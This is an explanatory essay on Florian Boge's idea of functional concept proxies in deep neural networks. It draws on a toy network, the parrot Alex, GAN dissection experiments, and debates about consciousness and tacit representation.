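# Functional concept proxies in deep neural networks

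## What a concept does for a thinker, and what a deep network contains

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or the start of a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by passing numbers through successive layers of simple arithmetic. Programmers choose the layout of the layers, and an automatic procedure then uses examples to set the numbers inside them. Such networks recognise objects, translate texts and predict the shapes of proteins. People use concepts to do comparable things. Someone who has the concept of a dog can pick dogs out in photographs and guess that a dog they meet will respond to "sit". Philosophers and cognitive scientists therefore ask whether anything inside a network does what concepts do for people.

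In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, the philosopher Florian Boge (2024) proposes the term "functional concept proxy" (proxy, for short) for an internal state that functions as a concept within some set of tasks but fails to do so for at least some tasks outside that set. He meant the term to mediate between people who describe a network as just a function fitted to data and people who describe it as an agent that forms its own concepts.

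AlphaFold2, Google's program for predicting protein structures, shows why the dispute persists. In the 2020 round of the field's standard contest, it far outperformed about a hundred rival methods, and in two thirds of the test cases its predictions fell within the accuracy of the laboratory measurements. When the full method came out, the bioinformaticians Jones and Thornton found it "a tiny bit disappointing" because it combined ideas already known in the field. Opinion split again in 2022, when a Google engineer became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. One critic whom Boge cites called it mystical to hope for understanding from parametric functions. By contrast, the philosopher Cameron Buckner holds that networks form category representations through a kind of abstraction, and López-Rubio that visual concepts emerge in them because such concepts are useful steps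 towards the final output.

Boge accepts that a network is a fitted function but denies that this makes it unremarkable. To a biochemist, a human body is a very complicated arrangement of molecules, yet it can do things that simpler arrangements cannot. The analogy is meant only to support this denial, and it gives no reason to think that networks have concepts. Deciding whether they do requires knowing what is inside them and what having a concept involves.

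### A network with two hidden units

Suppose that a network must report whether two objects differ in colour, and that each object is either red or green. Write 0 for red and 1 for green, so that the input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Between input and output sit two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, which compute

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

and the output is h₁ + h₂. The number that a hidden unit takes on for a given input is its activation.

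| First object | Second object | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | red | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| green | red | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| red | green | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| green | green | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the cut-off at zero, the two activations would always cancel, and the output would be 0 for every pair. The two hidden units form one layer. A deep network has several hidden layers, each of which takes the previous layer's activations as input. The network here has six adjustable numbers, called parameters: four weights, each 1 or −1, that multiply the inputs to the hidden units, and two weights, both 1, that multiply the activations passed to the output. Large networks have billions of parameters. Boge writes the whole network as a function f_θ(x), where x stands for the input data and θ for the parameters.

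These weights were easy to choose by hand, but in practice training finds them. Training needs a loss function, a formula that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. A common one is the average of the squared errors. Suppose that the weight from x₂ to h₁ is −0.5 when it should be −1. The network then outputs 0.5 for two green objects, where the right answer is 0, and makes no other mistake. The loss is 0.25 divided by four cases, or 0.0625. The training procedure calculates which direction of change in the weight would reduce the loss and moves the weight slightly in that direction, say to −0.6, which lowers the loss to 0.04. When engineers say that a network learns, they mean that such steps are repeated over all the weights and very many examples.

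Does this small network have a concept of difference? Both parties to the dispute could cite it in support of their view. It computes |x₁ − x₂|, the size of the difference between two numbers, and that formula is enough to predict everything it does. But it also contains a unit that is active only when the first object is green and the second red, and an output that sorts pairs by whether they match.

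### Concepts on a modest account

In *Concepts*, Khalidi (2023) separates five questions that researchers often conflate: what sort of thing a concept is, what gives it its content, how a thinker acquires it, what it takes to possess it, and what happens when the thinker activates it. The dispute about networks is mainly about possession. Khalidi distinguishes "intellectualist" theories of possession, which require language and higher cognitive abilities, from "minimalist" ones, which require only that a creature can discriminate between things and combine its representations in certain ways. Boge's view is close to the minimalist one. He takes a concept to be a relatively stable, revisable mental representation with at least some meaningful links to others, and says researchers posit concepts to explain how a thinker recognises things, draws inferences, and succeeds or fails in action.

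Much of this comes from the philosopher Elisabeth Camp. Philosophers since Descartes have tended to tie concepts to language, while psychologists readily credit animals with them. Camp argued in 2009 that the two usages share a core, systematicity, which is the capacity to recombine representations. Boge borrows her example of an imagined dog, D, that treats another dog, M, sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and always treats a third dog, N, as a threat. A fixed response to M and another to N would not produce this pattern. It looks more as though D has separate representations of M, N, *hunting partner* and *threat*, and combines them as the occasion requires. If that is right, D should also be able to come to treat N as a hunting partner. The account can be tested on combinations like this one, which D has never used.

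Camp requires stimulus independence in addition to recombination, which means that a creature can use a representation when the thing represented is not in front of it. Many animals meet this condition, since they can represent what lies at a distant place and travel there by a new route to get what they want. Shea (2022) similarly points out that experiments on concepts mostly present a stimulus and record how the participant sorts it, but people also use concepts to work out what to do, or what is true, when nothing in view prompts them.

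Quilty-Dunn rejects this condition. He argues that concepts are simply representations of a certain sort and that, in principle, having one requires no particular mental ability. He cites evidence that perception already delivers structured, concept-like representations of objects before a creature can use them in inference. If he is right, a test of abilities can at best give evidence of concepts, and a creature or machine that fails it might still have them. This does less damage to Boge's project than it might seem to. Boge needs an account of what concepts do for those who have them, because a state qualifies as a proxy by doing the same things.

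### The parrot Alex

Evidence from a real animal comes from Alex, an African Grey parrot that the psychologist Irene Pepperberg studied for many years. Alex had learned English labels for more than 80 objects. *Acquisition of the same/different concept by an African Grey parrot (Psittacus erithacus)* (Pepperberg, 1987) describes experiments in which he saw two objects at a time and was asked either "What's same?" or "What's different?". The objects could share or differ in colour, shape and material in any combination, and the right answer was the name of a category that was the same or different: "color", "shape" or "mah-mah", his word for matter. If he was asked what was different about a green wooden triangle and a blue wooden triangle, the right answer was "color", and naming either colour would be wrong.

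In *Comprehension of "absence" by an African Grey parrot*, Pepperberg (1988) then added pairs that were identical or had nothing in common, so that the right answer to one of the questions was "none". Alex answered correctly for 80.9 to 83.9 percent of pairs of familiar objects that had not been used in his training, and for 72.5 to 78.4 percent of pairs whose colours, shapes and materials were unfamiliar. Guessing evenly among the four words would have been right 25 percent of the time. The drop on unfamiliar material is small enough that memory for particular pairs cannot be the main explanation, although the evidence comes from one intensively trained bird.

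The format of the test matters, according to a column from Pepperberg's laboratory published by the bird-care company Lafeber. Many species notice when two things are identical, and experimenters can train many to notice when they are not, but the usual tasks don't let the animal show that it fully understands *same* and *different*. An animal could pick a matching object out of a row because it looks familiar, whereas Alex had to say in which respect two objects matched.

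Newen and Bartels (2007), in *Animal Minds and the Possession of Concepts*, based their account of concept possession on these results. They hold that to have a perceptual concept such as *red*, a creature must be able to represent the property stably across a range of objects, represent other properties of the same object, and pick out the redness even when nothing about the stimulus makes it stand out. It must also have what they call a minimal semantic net, in which *red* is classed as a colour. Boge gives the smallest such net, which contains *red*, a contrasting colour such as *green*, and two contrasting properties of another kind, such as *round* and *square*. An object can have either colour with either shape, but it cannot be both colours all over or have both shapes.

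### What this adds to sorting

A creature that gives one response to every red thing has sorted its stimuli, and psychologists call the extension of a response to similar stimuli "generalisation". On the modest account, having a concept requires more. Bartels and May (2015), in *Conceptuality as a demarcation criterion for knowledge-that versus knowledge-how*, point to tests in which Alex looked at one green, round object and heard either "What color?" or "What shape?". His answer changed with the question even though the object was the same, so he could not have been giving a single response triggered by the object.

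Bartels and May also require the second signal to stand for a category by which the creature sorts things or its own behaviour. Sensitivity to the signal is not enough, because the signal could simply switch the creature between two routines. Their example is a waiter who has carried coffee cups for years without spilling and without paying attention to their shape. Someone tells him that the cups come in two kinds, tall cylinders and shallow bowls, and he begins to notice that he handles the two differently. He has gained a way of classifying what he does, even if he is no better at balancing the cups.

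Marchi and Newen (2024) later set a slightly stricter standard in *Concepts are specifically structured and handled mental files*. They start from two abilities, recognising the same property or object again and registering it as a member of a category. They warn that if a bare version of these abilities were enough, concept possession would be indistinguishable from the selective responses of many simple organisms and machines. A child who has picked up the colour and texture of one toy car does not yet have the concept *car*. The child must also tell cars of varying colour and texture from a rich enough range of other things, such as toy dogs.

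By these standards the network with two hidden units has no concept of difference, although it gives correct outputs for a colour that was not in its training data. If a new colour, blue, is coded as 2, the output is still 0 for a matching pair and above 0 for any other. This happens only because blue is coded as a number and subtraction works on any number. Nothing in the network represents shape, and it has no input for specifying which respect is at issue, so it cannot place colour among other respects in which things differ. Transfer to new cases is thus weaker evidence of a concept than it first appears. Alex's answers were telling because he combined transfer with a choice between categories.

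Newen and Bartels say that a creature meets their conditions if attributing the relevant abilities is the most fruitful way to explain its behaviour. Every attribution therefore requires a comparison with rival explanations. For the small network, a one-line formula is clearly the better explanation. A network with billions of parameters can also be described completely by its arithmetic, but that description is too long for anyone to learn from it why the network classified a picture as a dog. An explanation in terms of something concept-like is more likely to be the most fruitful one for a network of that size.

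### Accounts that ask for more

Some philosophers would not credit Alex with concepts. Robert Brandom has often compared parrots with thermostats because both respond reliably to their surroundings without grasping what follows from what they "say". On his view, a parrot that calls every red thing "red" has not shown that it has the concept *red*, because it does not know that red things are coloured or that what is red all over is not green. Nelson (2020), in *What Frege asked Alex the Parrot*, uses Pepperberg's work to argue against Brandom. Donald Davidson went further than Brandom and held that nobody can have beliefs without having the concept of a belief. Newen and Bartels reject this because it requires thoughts about thoughts before there can be any thoughts. They keep a weaker requirement, that an animal can detect some of its own mistakes in sorting. Other accounts define concepts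 as elements of deliberate, conscious thinking.

These are serious positions about human thought, but applied to networks they decide the matter before anyone has examined one. If only conscious deliberators have concepts, then a network lacks them unless it is conscious, and no finding about how it classifies pictures bears on the answer. If only speakers have concepts, an image classifier is excluded by the kind of output it gives. Boge says that a rich enough notion excludes networks "by fiat", and he finds it more interesting to ask whether they fall short even of a modest one. The modest account also has a merit unrelated to machines, which is that it explains the behaviour of people and other animals in the same terms. Its danger is that too thin a notion would, by definition, attribute concepts to every thermostat, which the semantic net and stimulus independence are meant to prevent.

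### Being a representation and having one

On Boge's account, concepts are representations. A thing can represent something for the people who use it, or it can have representations itself, and the two are easy to confuse here. A street map represents a city for its reader but has no inner picture of the city. Scientific models also represent things for their users. A physicist who writes down an equation for a swinging pendulum uses one term to stand for its length and another for gravity. Boge points out that researchers do not use the individual weights of a network in this way. Some philosophers of science hold that the trained function as a whole represents the system the data came from, and he does not rule this out. But this would make the network a representation for scientists, and would leave open whether it has any representations itself, as D presumably has of M.

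What counts as a representation depends on the field. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the term, and adopts "internal state" as a neutral name for things like the activations of hidden units, which may or may not qualify. Computer scientists often call a state a representation if it merely carries information, meaning that it varies reliably with something in the world. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A stricter usage requires that the information bear on the system's goals or come in a format that the rest of the system could exploit. The signals that leave the retina contain information about the identity of the object in view, but it is so entangled that the brain must process the signals further before it can act on that information. The strictest usage requires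 the system to actually use the state, so that the state affects what happens downstream.

The small network shows that a unit can carry information the network doesn't use. If we change the weight between h₁ and the output from 1 to 0, the activation of h₁ still rises to 1 whenever the first object is green and the second red, so it carries the same information as before, in a very simple format. But the output for such a pair is now 0, the answer for a match. Baker and colleagues do not rank the usages, because each suits a different kind of research. The modest account of concepts requires the strictest usage, because researchers posit a concept to explain what its owner does, and a state without effects can't explain that.

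Actual use may still not be enough. An observer can accurately label h₁ "first green, second red", but the observer supplied that label. Boge doubts that a network's states have meaning of their own merely because people can describe them in meaningful terms. He therefore asks what causal role a state plays, and in which tasks, before asking whether it is a concept.

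## How a functional concept proxy is defined

In ordinary use, a proxy stands in for something else within limits. A board member who cannot attend a meeting may send a proxy, who can do what she could have done there but does not take over her other duties in the company. Statisticians use a proxy variable when they cannot measure a trait directly but can measure something that correlates strongly with it. The correlation is usually imperfect, and the variable does not have all the trait's effects. Boge makes such limits part of what a proxy is and builds his definition in three steps.

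He first defines proxies in general. Let C be a set of contexts. x is a proxy for y relative to C if x plays the same roles as y in every context in C but fails to do so in at least one context outside C. In the example of the board member's substitute, C includes the vote but not the board member's daily work.

In Boge's account, the substitute voter plays a legal role, and a proxy variable plays an inferential one, because researchers draw conclusions from it. He takes a concept's roles to be causal. A state's causal role covers what typically causes it and what it causes, including inferences and outward behaviour. For example, when someone with the concept *dog* sees the right sort of shape, the concept contributes to their saying "look, that cute dog" and to their inferring that the animal may respond to "sit". If the roles in the general definition are causal, x is a functional proxy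 for y.

The term echoes functionalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the doctrine that a mental state is the state it is because of its causal relations to sensory stimulation, other mental states and behaviour. Boge's account requires only that concepts have causal roles, whether or not there is more to a concept than its roles. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, summarises proxies as states that take over a concept's inferential role in certain contexts. The causal wording is useful in practice because experimenters can switch a state off and observe what changes.

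The last step replaces contexts with tasks and y with a concept. The tasks, T, may include sorting things into given classes, finding new classes for them, and inferring from past cases to future ones. In the published definition, x is a functional concept proxy relative to T if it plays all the same causal roles as a concept in any task in T, but not in at least one task outside T. A concept here is "any relatively stable, revisable mental representation" that researchers posit to explain its owner's cognition and successes.

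### A state for "tree"

One of Boge's examples comes from a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other. One network, the generator, turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and the other learns to distinguish these pictures from photographs. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) examined a generator trained on photographs of churches. They found hidden units that were active where the finished picture showed trees. As they switched off more of these units, the trees thinned out while the buildings stayed. When they switched the units on elsewhere in a picture, trees that suited the surroundings appeared there.

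Here x is the pattern of activity across these units, and y is a person's concept of a tree. T contains three tasks: making a picture of a church with trees beside it, making the same picture without the trees, and adding a tree at a suitable spot. The generator uses the units for these tasks as a person would use the concept. Pointing out the trees in a photograph is outside T. A person uses the concept for that too, but the generator's only input is a list of random numbers, so no photograph can activate its "tree" state.

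The definition is easier to check when written in terms of sets. Let H be the set of tasks that the human concept serves, and N the set of tasks that the network state serves. A concept or state "serves" a task if it plays the causal roles by which the human or network succeeds at that task. For simplicity, assume that a concept and a state that serve the same task play the same roles in it.

| Tasks | Human concept | Network state | Example for "tree" |
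|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of H and N | serves | serves | Making a picture of a church with trees |
| In H only | serves | does not serve | Pointing out the trees in a photograph |
| In N only | does not serve | serves | Computing the colour of every pixel in a lifelike treetop |

The state is then a proxy for the concept relative to T if T is a non-empty part of the overlap and at least one task lies in H only. This picture is a reconstruction. In a footnote, Boge uses T′ for the tasks at which the network fails, and then describes the shared successes as the overlap of T′ and T. No task can be both a failure and a shared success, so the second T′ must stand for something else. His main point is still clear enough to state: each set may contain tasks that the other lacks, so a proxy is different from a concept and need not be an inferior copy of it.

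The reconstruction also shows that long division should not count as a failure, because the concept of a tree plays no part in it. Nor should a task at which only the network succeeds. A state that is a proxy relative to a set of tasks T is also a proxy relative to any subset of T, so a claim about a proxy becomes weaker as T shrinks. The claim is strongest when T is the whole overlap.

### An alternative wording

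Boge gives another version in *B1 Progress Report*, an undated set of talk slides that probably predates the published text, since it lists the paper as part of a project in progress. Here x must again play all the same causal roles as a stable, contentful state that underlies human reasoning about the tasks in T. It must also differ from the concept "in further defining properties", but it need not fail at anything. One such property is a connection to conscious mental representations, which the concept has and x lacks.

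For today's networks the two wordings agree, provided that these networks are not conscious and fail somewhere. They come apart in imagined cases.

| Imagined network state | Talk slides | Published paper |
|---|---|---|
| Fills the roles in T, fails elsewhere, no link to consciousness | proxy | proxy |
| Fills the roles in every task, no link to consciousness | proxy | not a proxy |
| Fills the roles in T, fails elsewhere, linked to consciousness | not a proxy | proxy |
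| Fills the roles in every task, linked to consciousness | not a proxy | not a proxy |

The difference between the slides' definition and the published one matters most for a network that filled every role of a concept without being conscious. Under the slides' definition, its state would still be a proxy, however much the network could do. This comes close to excluding networks by fiat, which Boge rejects in the paper. Under the published definition, the state would no longer be a proxy, and anyone who still denied that it was a concept would need an argument.

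The published definition could still require consciousness indirectly, if success at some task depends on it. Boge mentions a task in which someone must imagine an object and draw inferences from the mental image. If only conscious beings can do this, no unconscious network could fill every role. But if a network gives the right answers without imagining the object, it has done the task only if the task was to give the answers rather than to do the imagining, and the definition doesn't specify which.

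The published wording is also broader than the slides, which tie y to human reasoning. In the paper, the concept's owner can be any creature whose behaviour a concept would explain. Boge suggests that some organisms, perhaps plants, might have proxies where people and many animals have concepts.

### Doors, regressions and support vector machines

Boge intends the definition to be permissive, so that something that is "just" a parametric function can satisfy it. A referee asked how permissive it was and proposed several cases.

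One example was a linear regression, a formula that predicts a quantity by multiplying several others by fitted coefficients and adding up the results. If a researcher includes a term for socio-economic status, Boge replies, the model presumably has a proxy for that concept, but only because the researcher put it in by hand. He gives the same answer for an automatic door with an electric eye and the concept *person*. The door opens when someone approaches, as a doorman would, although it may also open for a large dog. If engineers trained the door by reinforcement learning, in which a machine receives rewards for good outcomes, it might even develop proxies for things that nobody designed it to recognise, though whether this is plausible would depend on positive evidence.

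A support vector machine learns a boundary between classes, such as pictures of dogs and all other pictures. Boge counts it as a kind of shallow neural network and can imagine one that develops proxies for ears and tails, even though its training pictures are labeled only for dogs. He writes that whether any actually does depends on whether researchers can relate its internal values to meaningful elements of a picture. He knows of evidence for such a relation only in deep networks.

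This answer fits poorly with his reply to the referee that a proxy need not be an interpretable part of a system. Researchers posit concepts in people because of what people can do, without first finding the concepts in the brain, and he thinks a system's performance can justify positing a proxy in the same way. The two replies are compatible if interpretable parts are the usual evidence for proxies but proxies can exist without them.

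There are good reasons not to require a proxy to be interpretable. *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?* (Raez, 2022) finds evidence that networks can represent non-trivial inferential relations between concepts, but Raez considers people's ability to identify the concepts severely limited. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) argues that these models' capacity to represent is largely global and does not break down into stable local parts. If Duede is right, a search for the units that stand for trees could fail even in a network that handles trees well.

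However, dropping the condition can make the definition less informative. It assigns causal roles to x, and if nobody can say what x is, the only available candidate may be the network as a whole. Claiming that the network contains a proxy for *tree* then means little more than that it performs as someone with the concept would. Freiesleben's own test avoids this problem because someone has to specify a part of the model, either a single unit or a combination of many, before the test can begin. Under his test, the part represents a concept if it becomes active for instances of the concept and if removing or manipulating it takes away or changes the concept's role in the prediction.

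### Why "self-developed" matters

If doors and regressions can have proxies, having one does not make a deep network special. Boge agrees, and says deep networks stand out because they develop proxies themselves. Two older AI programs show why the word "develop" matters.

Terry Winograd's SHRDLU simulated a robot arm that moved blocks, and people could type questions and commands to it. The program could work out what the word "it" referred to in a sentence, and could answer whether a block can support a pyramid by finding an actual example. Boge allows that SHRDLU may have had proxies for *block* and *pyramid*, but he doubts that it developed them from scratch, even though its deductive system could seem to alter what it treated as true of pyramids.

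Patrick Winston's program is a harder case. It constructed a formal description of arches from examples and counterexamples. Nobody had given it such a description, so it seems to have developed a proxy for *arch* relative to the task of producing such descriptions. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that the program had received a list of the relevant features and relations in advance, including "left-of", "above" and "supported by". It therefore did not have to discover which features of a scene matter.

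Boge offers two replies without choosing between them. The first is that the programmer may have implicitly supplied the proxy along with the vocabulary, so the program only made it explicit. The second is that the program may have developed a proxy itself, but could have done so only for things its vocabulary could describe. On the second reply, the difference between Winston's program and a deep network is one of extent.

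It seems better to ask how much people supplied than whether they supplied anything, because people choose every network's layout, loss function and training examples. But they do not always supply the category. Bau and colleagues used labels for trees only to search a generator that was already trained, so its "tree" state depends little on anyone having decided that trees matter. People who train a classifier on pictures labelled "dog" have supplied the category *dog* but may have supplied nothing about ears. People supplied the vocabulary to Winston's program and the finished term to the regression.

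"Self-developed" describes how a state came about, which can vary while everything the state does stays the same. For example, someone can set the six weights of the small network that detects whether two objects differ in colour by hand, or training can arrive at the same values. The two copies then give the same output for every input, and each of the two hidden units has the same effects in both. If one copy has a proxy for *different*, so does the other, but only the trained copy could have developed it. A definition that mentions only causal roles therefore cannot include the condition that a proxy is self-developed, which has to be an additional claim about how the network acquired the state.

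Boge nevertheless denies that everything with fitted parameters develops proxies. He would find it nonsensical to say that the Rydberg formula does, though it has one adjustable constant and gives the spacing of the lines in a spectrum. Deep networks differ, he argues, because they can in principle learn a very wide range of relations between inputs and outputs, and because their training can resemble the pursuit of an aim. The first reason seems stronger. Fitting the constant in the Rydberg formula does not change the form of the equation, and the formula has no intermediate step whose role could emerge from the data, whereas a network has hidden units with no assigned role before training.

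### Some concept or every concept

The published wording needs a small correction because it uses "any" in two senses. The state must play the right roles in "any" task in T, which means every task. It must also play the roles of "any" suitable mental representation, which here means some suitable representation. If it meant every one, the generator's state would have to play the roles of *tree*, *church* and *justice* at once, which no state could do.

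It also has to be the same concept throughout. Otherwise a state could pass by doing the work of *tree* in one task and of *green* in the next. Write R(s, t) for the set of causal roles that s plays in task t. Then x is a functional concept proxy for a concept y, relative to T, if

R(y, t) ⊆ R(x, t) for every t in T, and

R(y, t′) ⊄ R(x, t′) for some t′ outside T.

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on its left is also in the set on its right, and ⊄ means that something in the set on the left is not in the set on the right. This version restores a feature of Boge's general definition, in which x was a proxy *for y*.

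The version above also allows a network state to have effects that the concept lacks. This matters because Boge counts erroneous links to meaningless material, as well as missing links, among the signs of a mere proxy. For instance, picture generators sometimes add greyish-violet smudges to bedrooms. Such an extra effect is harmless unless it prevents success at some task, as a smudge can when the picture has to pass for a photograph.

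### Who chooses the tasks

The definition does not restrict T, and the person who claims to have found a proxy normally chooses it. Suppose T contains only one task, answering "tree" when shown a particular photograph. A program that stores that photograph and the word would succeed at this task and fail when shown a different photograph, as the definition requires. The claim that the program has a proxy for *tree* would then be true but uninteresting.

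A less obvious danger is adjusting T after seeing the results. When a network fails at a task in T, someone defending the claim that it has a proxy can say the task belonged outside T, where the definition requires failure anyway. Boge makes this easy by treating a slightly altered picture as a slightly altered task. Any misclassified picture could then be counted as support for the claim, so none could refute it. Boge is aware that the verdict depends on which tasks are selected. He remarks that if the tests had happened not to activate the units that produce smudges, the generator would have "reproduced bedrooms just fine".

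The remedy is to fix T in advance and on independent grounds. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022), for example, starts from a specific theory of concepts, on which "gray" and "car" combine into "gray car" and the meaning of the whole follows predictably from the parts. It then uses several kinds of evaluation to test whether a network is consistent with that theory. A researcher who does this cannot quietly drop a task that turns out badly. But the result depends on the theory, and someone who thinks concepts work differently would choose other tests.

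Even a minor difference between tasks can change which state qualifies. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied function vectors, which are compact patterns of activity that causally drive a language model's performance on a task it has learned from examples in its input. They extracted these patterns from open-ended and multiple-choice questions about the same concept. The two patterns were nearly at right angles to each other, so they had almost nothing in common. A researcher who included only multiple-choice questions in T could therefore identify a different state from the one that drives the model's answers to open-ended questions. The team also found patterns that were more stable across formats, which would be better candidates for a broader T.

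The requirement that the state fail somewhere is also too easy to meet. The generator cannot point out trees in a photograph because it has no input for photographs, so this failure is not evidence about its "tree" state in particular. A blind person cannot do the task either, yet nobody would conclude that the person has only a proxy for *tree*. A failure is informative if it persists when the system has the inputs and outputs it needs.

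Bau and colleagues observed a case that comes closer to this standard. They switched on door units at various places in the generated church pictures. Doors appeared on buildings, in a matching size and style, but the researchers could not produce a door in the sky. A person who has the concept of a door can draw one in the sky on request. The generator can draw both doors and sky, so the failure must come from how its "door" state combines with the rest of the picture. The door units may not be the only cause, because later layers can suppress their effect.

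### How much of a role a state must play

The requirement that x play *all* the same causal roles is too strong if taken literally. When a person draws a churchyard, her concept of a tree may also remind her of a garden or enable her to say what she is drawing. The generator's units have no such effects, so under the literal requirement they would not be a proxy for *tree* even in the task of making a picture with trees.

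An obvious fix is to count only the roles that contribute to success at the task, but it is unclear how finely to describe those roles. If only inputs and outputs matter, playing the same role means little more than giving the same answer, so a network that reaches the right answer by an entirely different route would count. Including every intermediate inference might mean that two people who think about trees in different ways do not share the concept of a tree.

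In practice Boge takes a middle course. He treats the experiment with trees as sufficient evidence that the state is a candidate for being a proxy, since it shows that an internal state operates between input and output, but not that every intermediate step resembles a human one. The state may still play the role only in part. In pictures of conference rooms, Bau and colleagues could remove most of the people, curtains or windows by switching off 20 of the 512 units in a layer. When they did the same for tables and chairs, these became smaller or sparser but rarely disappeared, so the units were only part of what produced them. The researchers suspect that the generator had never learned to generate conference rooms without chairs, because a conference room always has them.

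A definition that allowed for degrees would fit such results better. Freiesleben says that learning a concept comes in degrees. For example, a child may be able to add positive numbers but make mistakes when one is negative. For networks, one could likewise ask how much of a concept's role a state plays, and in how many tasks. This would give up the sharp line in Boge's definition between states that play all the roles and states that don't.

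The child also poses a problem for the definition. Whatever enables her to add plays the role of the concept *addition* in every problem with positive numbers but not in problems with negative ones, so it counts as a proxy relative to the positive-number problems. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech would likewise have only a proxy for the botanist's concept *elm*. If we accept that people also have many proxies, the term would no longer mark a difference between people and networks. To preserve that difference, the standard would have to be an ordinary person's concept, including its gaps.

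### What separates a very good proxy from a concept

Suppose engineers keep fixing the ways the generator's "tree" state falls short of the human concept. They give the generator a camera and language, and they enable it to revise the state when someone tells it something new about trees. Eventually the state serves every task that the human concept serves, and it no longer counts as a proxy under the published definition. A functionalist would say it has become a concept, because functionalists hold that a concept is nothing more than its role.

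If so, a very good proxy differs from a concept only in the few tasks at which it still fails. Boge seems partly open to this view, since he expects that systems with several kinds of input could make it much more defensible to attribute concepts to networks. That expectation would be odd if no improvement in what networks do could count towards attributing concepts to them.

Some of the remaining tasks might be hard to remove. In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea replies to Sarah Fisher's commentary on concepts in language models, noting that these models lack many of the special-purpose systems in which people run simulations and do not seem to have sensorimotor representations or a cognitive map of space. A person can judge whether a ladder will reach a branch by picturing the scene. A model might answer correctly from text alone, which would again raise the question of how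 finely to describe a role.

On other accounts, a state could fill every present role of a person's concept and still differ from it. Khalidi regards concepts as functional kinds, but he holds that which concept a thinker has is determined by the concept's history as well as by the thinker's ability to tell things apart and draw inferences. Two states with identical present effects could therefore differ if they came about differently, as the trained and handwritten copies of the small network did.

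History would not obviously prevent network states in general from being concepts. The generator's "tree" state arose from training on pictures that contained trees, which is at least somewhat like how a child learns what trees are. A handwritten state would be more vulnerable to the objection. If history does not rule out the trained state, the main remaining reason to deny that it is a concept would be its lack of any connection to conscious representation, a consideration Boge removed from his definition.

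## Why such states are not credited with conscious representation

Boge left consciousness out of his published definition, but it gives him one of his two reasons for saying that networks have proxies rather than concepts. The other reason concerns the links between concepts and does not depend on this one. The argument from consciousness runs as follows:

1. To have a concept, a thing must have representations of its own.
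2. Representations that a thinker has in this sense are mental.
3. Many philosophers assume that mentality has some connection with consciousness.
4. There is little evidence that present-day networks are conscious.
5. We should therefore be cautious about saying that networks have concepts.

Boge claims only that evidence of consciousness in these networks is missing. Good evidence of it in a network would remove this reason for caution. He does not claim that machines cannot be conscious, and he grants that ruling out consciousness for anything made of silicon might be "carbon chauvinism".

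A lack of evidence counts against a claim only if someone has looked in a way that would probably have found it. Boge supports the claim about evidence by recalling the Google engineer who thought LaMDA was sentient. The chatbot's skilful descriptions of its supposed feelings had convinced him, but many AI researchers criticised his conclusion, and Google suspended him. The episode shows what researchers believed, but not what was happening inside the chatbot. They did have good reason for doubt, because LaMDA learned from text by people, who often write about their feelings, so it could have produced such descriptions whether or not it felt anything.

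The argument also fits poorly with the modest account of concepts, which Boge chose partly to avoid questions in the philosophy of mind. Nobody had to show that the parrot Alex was conscious before crediting him with the concepts *same* and *different*. Boge could answer that the question never arose because people already had other grounds for thinking parrots conscious, such as their nervous systems. But then consciousness was an unstated condition for having concepts, and Boge would need to defend it.

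### The imagined triangle

Boge defends the link between concepts and consciousness with an example. Someone who has the concept *triangle* pictures one, mentally varies the lengths of its sides, and infers that the angles must add up to a constant. She may be unable to put her reasoning fully into words. The conscious picture seems to explain why she drew the inference, and researchers posit concepts to explain inferences. An unconscious system would then lack something that contributes to what the concept does for her.

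It is unclear, however, whether the picture leads her to this generalisation because she experiences it or because of the information in it. A program can store three side lengths and calculate the angles with trigonometry. For sides of 3, 4 and 5, it gets about 36.9, 53.1 and 90 degrees, and for sides of 4, 5 and 6, about 41.4, 55.8 and 82.8. Both sets add up to 180, and the program can try as many other triangles as we like, reaching the same generalisation without any imagery.

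Imagery may still play a role in the person's reasoning, since she relies on a spatial layout in which widening one angle visibly narrows the others, rather than doing trigonometry in her head. But a machine could also store a layout, as a grid of points, and use it for further inferences. Boge's example combines the layout, its availability for inference and the experience of seeing it, so it cannot show that the experience adds anything to the other two.

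The entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes patients who lack the motor abilities and the motor activity in the brain that normally go with thinking about objects such as hammers. These patients can still name pictures of the objects and say what people use them for. The finding concerns movement rather than conscious imagery, but it suggests that not everything that normally accompanies a concept is necessary for having it.

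### Tacit representation

The strongest reply to the argument is that many representations never become conscious. Boge cites an encyclopedia entry by the philosopher Martin Davies that surveys "tacit" representations. Researchers posit these to explain intelligent-looking behaviour, and their owner need not be conscious of them or able to put them into words. For example, according to the entry, English speakers hear a sharp difference between "r" and "l" but need not have any representation of the "r" sound that they could use in deliberate thought. If people have unconscious representations, a network might too.

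The reply also has a gap, because the example shows at most that representations can be unconscious. The entry does not count the representation of "r" as a concept, since it reserves that term for elements of deliberate conscious thought. It allows that concepts may turn out to occur in unconscious processing too, but these would be representations of a type that can also figure in conscious thought, and a network without consciousness could not have any representations of that type. Someone who relies on tacit representation therefore needs the modest account of concepts, which does not impose this condition.

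Boge raises a different difficulty. Researchers usually place tacit representations at a "sub-personal" level, meaning that they belong to part of a person's mental machinery rather than to the whole person, but that machinery is still part of something conscious. John Searle, Colin McGinn and Uriah Kriegel have all argued that even unconscious intentionality ultimately depends on consciousness. Intentionality is aboutness, the feature that makes a thought about Paris rather than about Rome or nothing at all. For example, someone in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. It is natural to say that her belief is about Paris because she could bring it to mind when she wakes up. On such a view, a person's unconscious states can get their aboutness from her conscious ones, but the states of a network that is never conscious cannot get it this way.

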